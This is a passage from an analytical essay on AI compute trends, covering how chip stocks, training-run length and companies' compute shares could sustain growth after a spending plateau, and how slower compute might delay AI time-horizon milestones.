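| 2 | 1.65x | 1.52x |
| 3 | 1.54x | 1.41x |
| 4 | 1.47x | 1.33x |
| 5 and later | 1.40x | 1.25x |

In the first case the stock grows 7.1x in four years, compared with 3.8x from price-performance alone. The extra growth ends once every chip in service dates from the last boom year or later. If chips lasted seven years, the extra growth would continue for six years instead of four. The example starts close to present conditions, since the compute sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year by Epoch's figure.

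The result is very different if companies only replace chips as they wear out, so that the money invested in the installed stock stops rising. At the end of the boom, the chips in service cost 1.94 times the last year's spending, but those due to retire the next year cost only a sixteenth of it, because companies bought them four doublings of spending earlier. Replacing only those would cut chipmakers' sales by 94%, and the stock of compute would grow just 1.05x in the first year. Growth would then speed up as the larger purchases of later boom years came due for replacement. It would average 1.4x a year over five years, because each dollar's worth of old hardware would have been replaced by hardware with 5.4 times the compute.

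Flat spending would also buy more chips once the buildings exist. A comment under Nesov's post describes a steady state in which one AI company spends $200 billion every two years on 5 GW of data centres, with $140 billion going to computing hardware and $60 billion to everything else. If later generations of chips could use the same buildings, power lines and cooling, the whole $200 billion could go to hardware, 1.43 times as much as before. The commenter expects this to raise the total slowly to 10 GW during the 2030s. Reusing them depends on chips' power and cooling needs no longer changing, but rack power has been rising with every Nvidia generation.

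### Longer runs and larger shares

Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a time, because each run uses only part of that stock for part of a year. This can happen if runs last longer, if companies give training a larger share of their chips, or if those companies acquire a larger share of the world's chips.

The limit on length comes from the cost of starting early. A company that begins a run now commits to today's algorithms and hardware, while one that waits starts with better ones. Suppose that hardware and algorithms together improve at a logarithmic rate g per year, and that the model has to be ready on a fixed date. A run that starts T years before that date does useful work in proportion to

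T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the continuous annual rate at which algorithms and hardware together improve. Epoch AI uses annual gains of 3x for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware, so g = ln(4.05) ≈ 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's median estimate, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months. Epoch expects the trend in run length to reach that point around May 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029.

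Sevilla and Edelman think companies will stop training earlier, at three to six months, because they still have to fine-tune the model afterward and want to sell it quickly. If progress slowed to 2x a year for algorithms and 1.25x for hardware, the best length would be 13 months. A plateau would therefore give developers a reason to train for longer, which would offset a little of the slowdown.

AI companies use only a small share of their chips for the main training run. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that OpenAI uses a tenth of its research compute for training and the rest for experiments. Raising the training share to 40% would allow a run four times as large, but the experiments that improve algorithms would lose a third of their chips. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch concludes that shifting chips to training in this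 way could keep training compute growing 5x a year for only one to two years after a company's total compute slows.

The leading companies could also increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If the top two started at 20% and grew 4x a year while the world's stock grew 3x, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow little faster than the industry.

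Keeping the top companies' compute growing 4x a year would then require total capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. Epoch is less confident in the estimates of each company's compute than in its usual data, and assuming a different delay between selling and installing chips would change the companies' shares. The conclusion is less sensitive to these uncertainties, because the top companies run out of room to increase their share within a few years whether they start at 15% or 25%.

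Extending training runs from the 3.5 months Nesov assumes to 8.6 months would multiply training compute by 2.5. A larger training share and a larger share of world compute would each multiply it by 4, bringing the total from all three reserves to about 40x. If hardware supplied 1.4x growth a year, these reserves could keep training runs growing 5x a year for about three years. With the extra growth in the installed stock after a spending plateau, they might last three and a half.

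Very large runs may hit a technical limit before companies use up these reserves. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with the technology available when it was published, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because moving data between chips would take longer than the arithmetic. That is less than half the compute of Nesov's 2028 model and a fifth of the 10^29 FLOP run that Sevilla and Edelman expect by 2030. Longer runs would raise the limit, as would the faster memory and optical links on chipmakers' roadmaps.

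### Slower compute and AI capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI's abilities. They use the time horizon defined by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially.

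Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute, and each further improvement is harder to find:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

After a period of adjustment, the level of the algorithms (A) grows at λ/β times the rate of the compute used for experiments (E), where β and λ are positive constants. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

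This last step assumes that each doubling of training compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, whatever the scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Across four orders of magnitude of compute, they found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot. Its slope was about 0.45, so doubling compute multiplied the horizon by about 1.37. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for training runs that were not efficiently sized. However, the evidence comes from only two families, most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

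The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. It also assumes that FLOP per dollar improves as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay from slower compute |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
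| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because AI systems reach the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly. The last row uses a curve that bends downwards, which fits the data slightly better than the straight line, so the main forecast may understate the delays.

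OpenAI's projections include rising spending, so compute would grow more slowly if spending plateaued. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If that continued, compute growth of 1.4x a year would double the time horizon about every two years instead of every seven months. Growth of 1.25x a year would double it about every three years, and 1.15x about every five.

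The model treats experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, so the calculation excludes any speedup that AI systems could bring to algorithmic research without more compute. Adding human researchers changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But a large workforce of AI researchers could change the result much more if ideas, rather than experiments, limit progress.

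The assumption that past growth was steady has also weakened. Astral Codex Ten points to a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when developers began letting models use more compute while answering. If horizons can rise faster without a matching rise in research compute, they depend less on it than the model assumes, and AI systems would reach more milestones before compute growth slows.

A plateau would probably take time to affect progress. A commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn to use the compute they have. The model also implies some delay, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out for simplicity. If λ is 1 and compute growth drops suddenly from 4x to 1.4x a year, the rate of algorithmic progress takes about 14 months to halve.

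Nesov gives a shortage of text as a reason to expect less from compute after 2028 than the model predicts. A 5 × 10^28 FLOP model of the most compute-efficient kind would need about 1,400 trillion tokens of text. He thinks developers might have 100 trillion good ones, so they would have to train on each 14 times. The 2019–2025 relationship between compute and ability comes from years when more text was always available. The same growth in compute might therefore improve ability less in the 2030s, unless video, synthetic text or practice problems can make up for the missing text.
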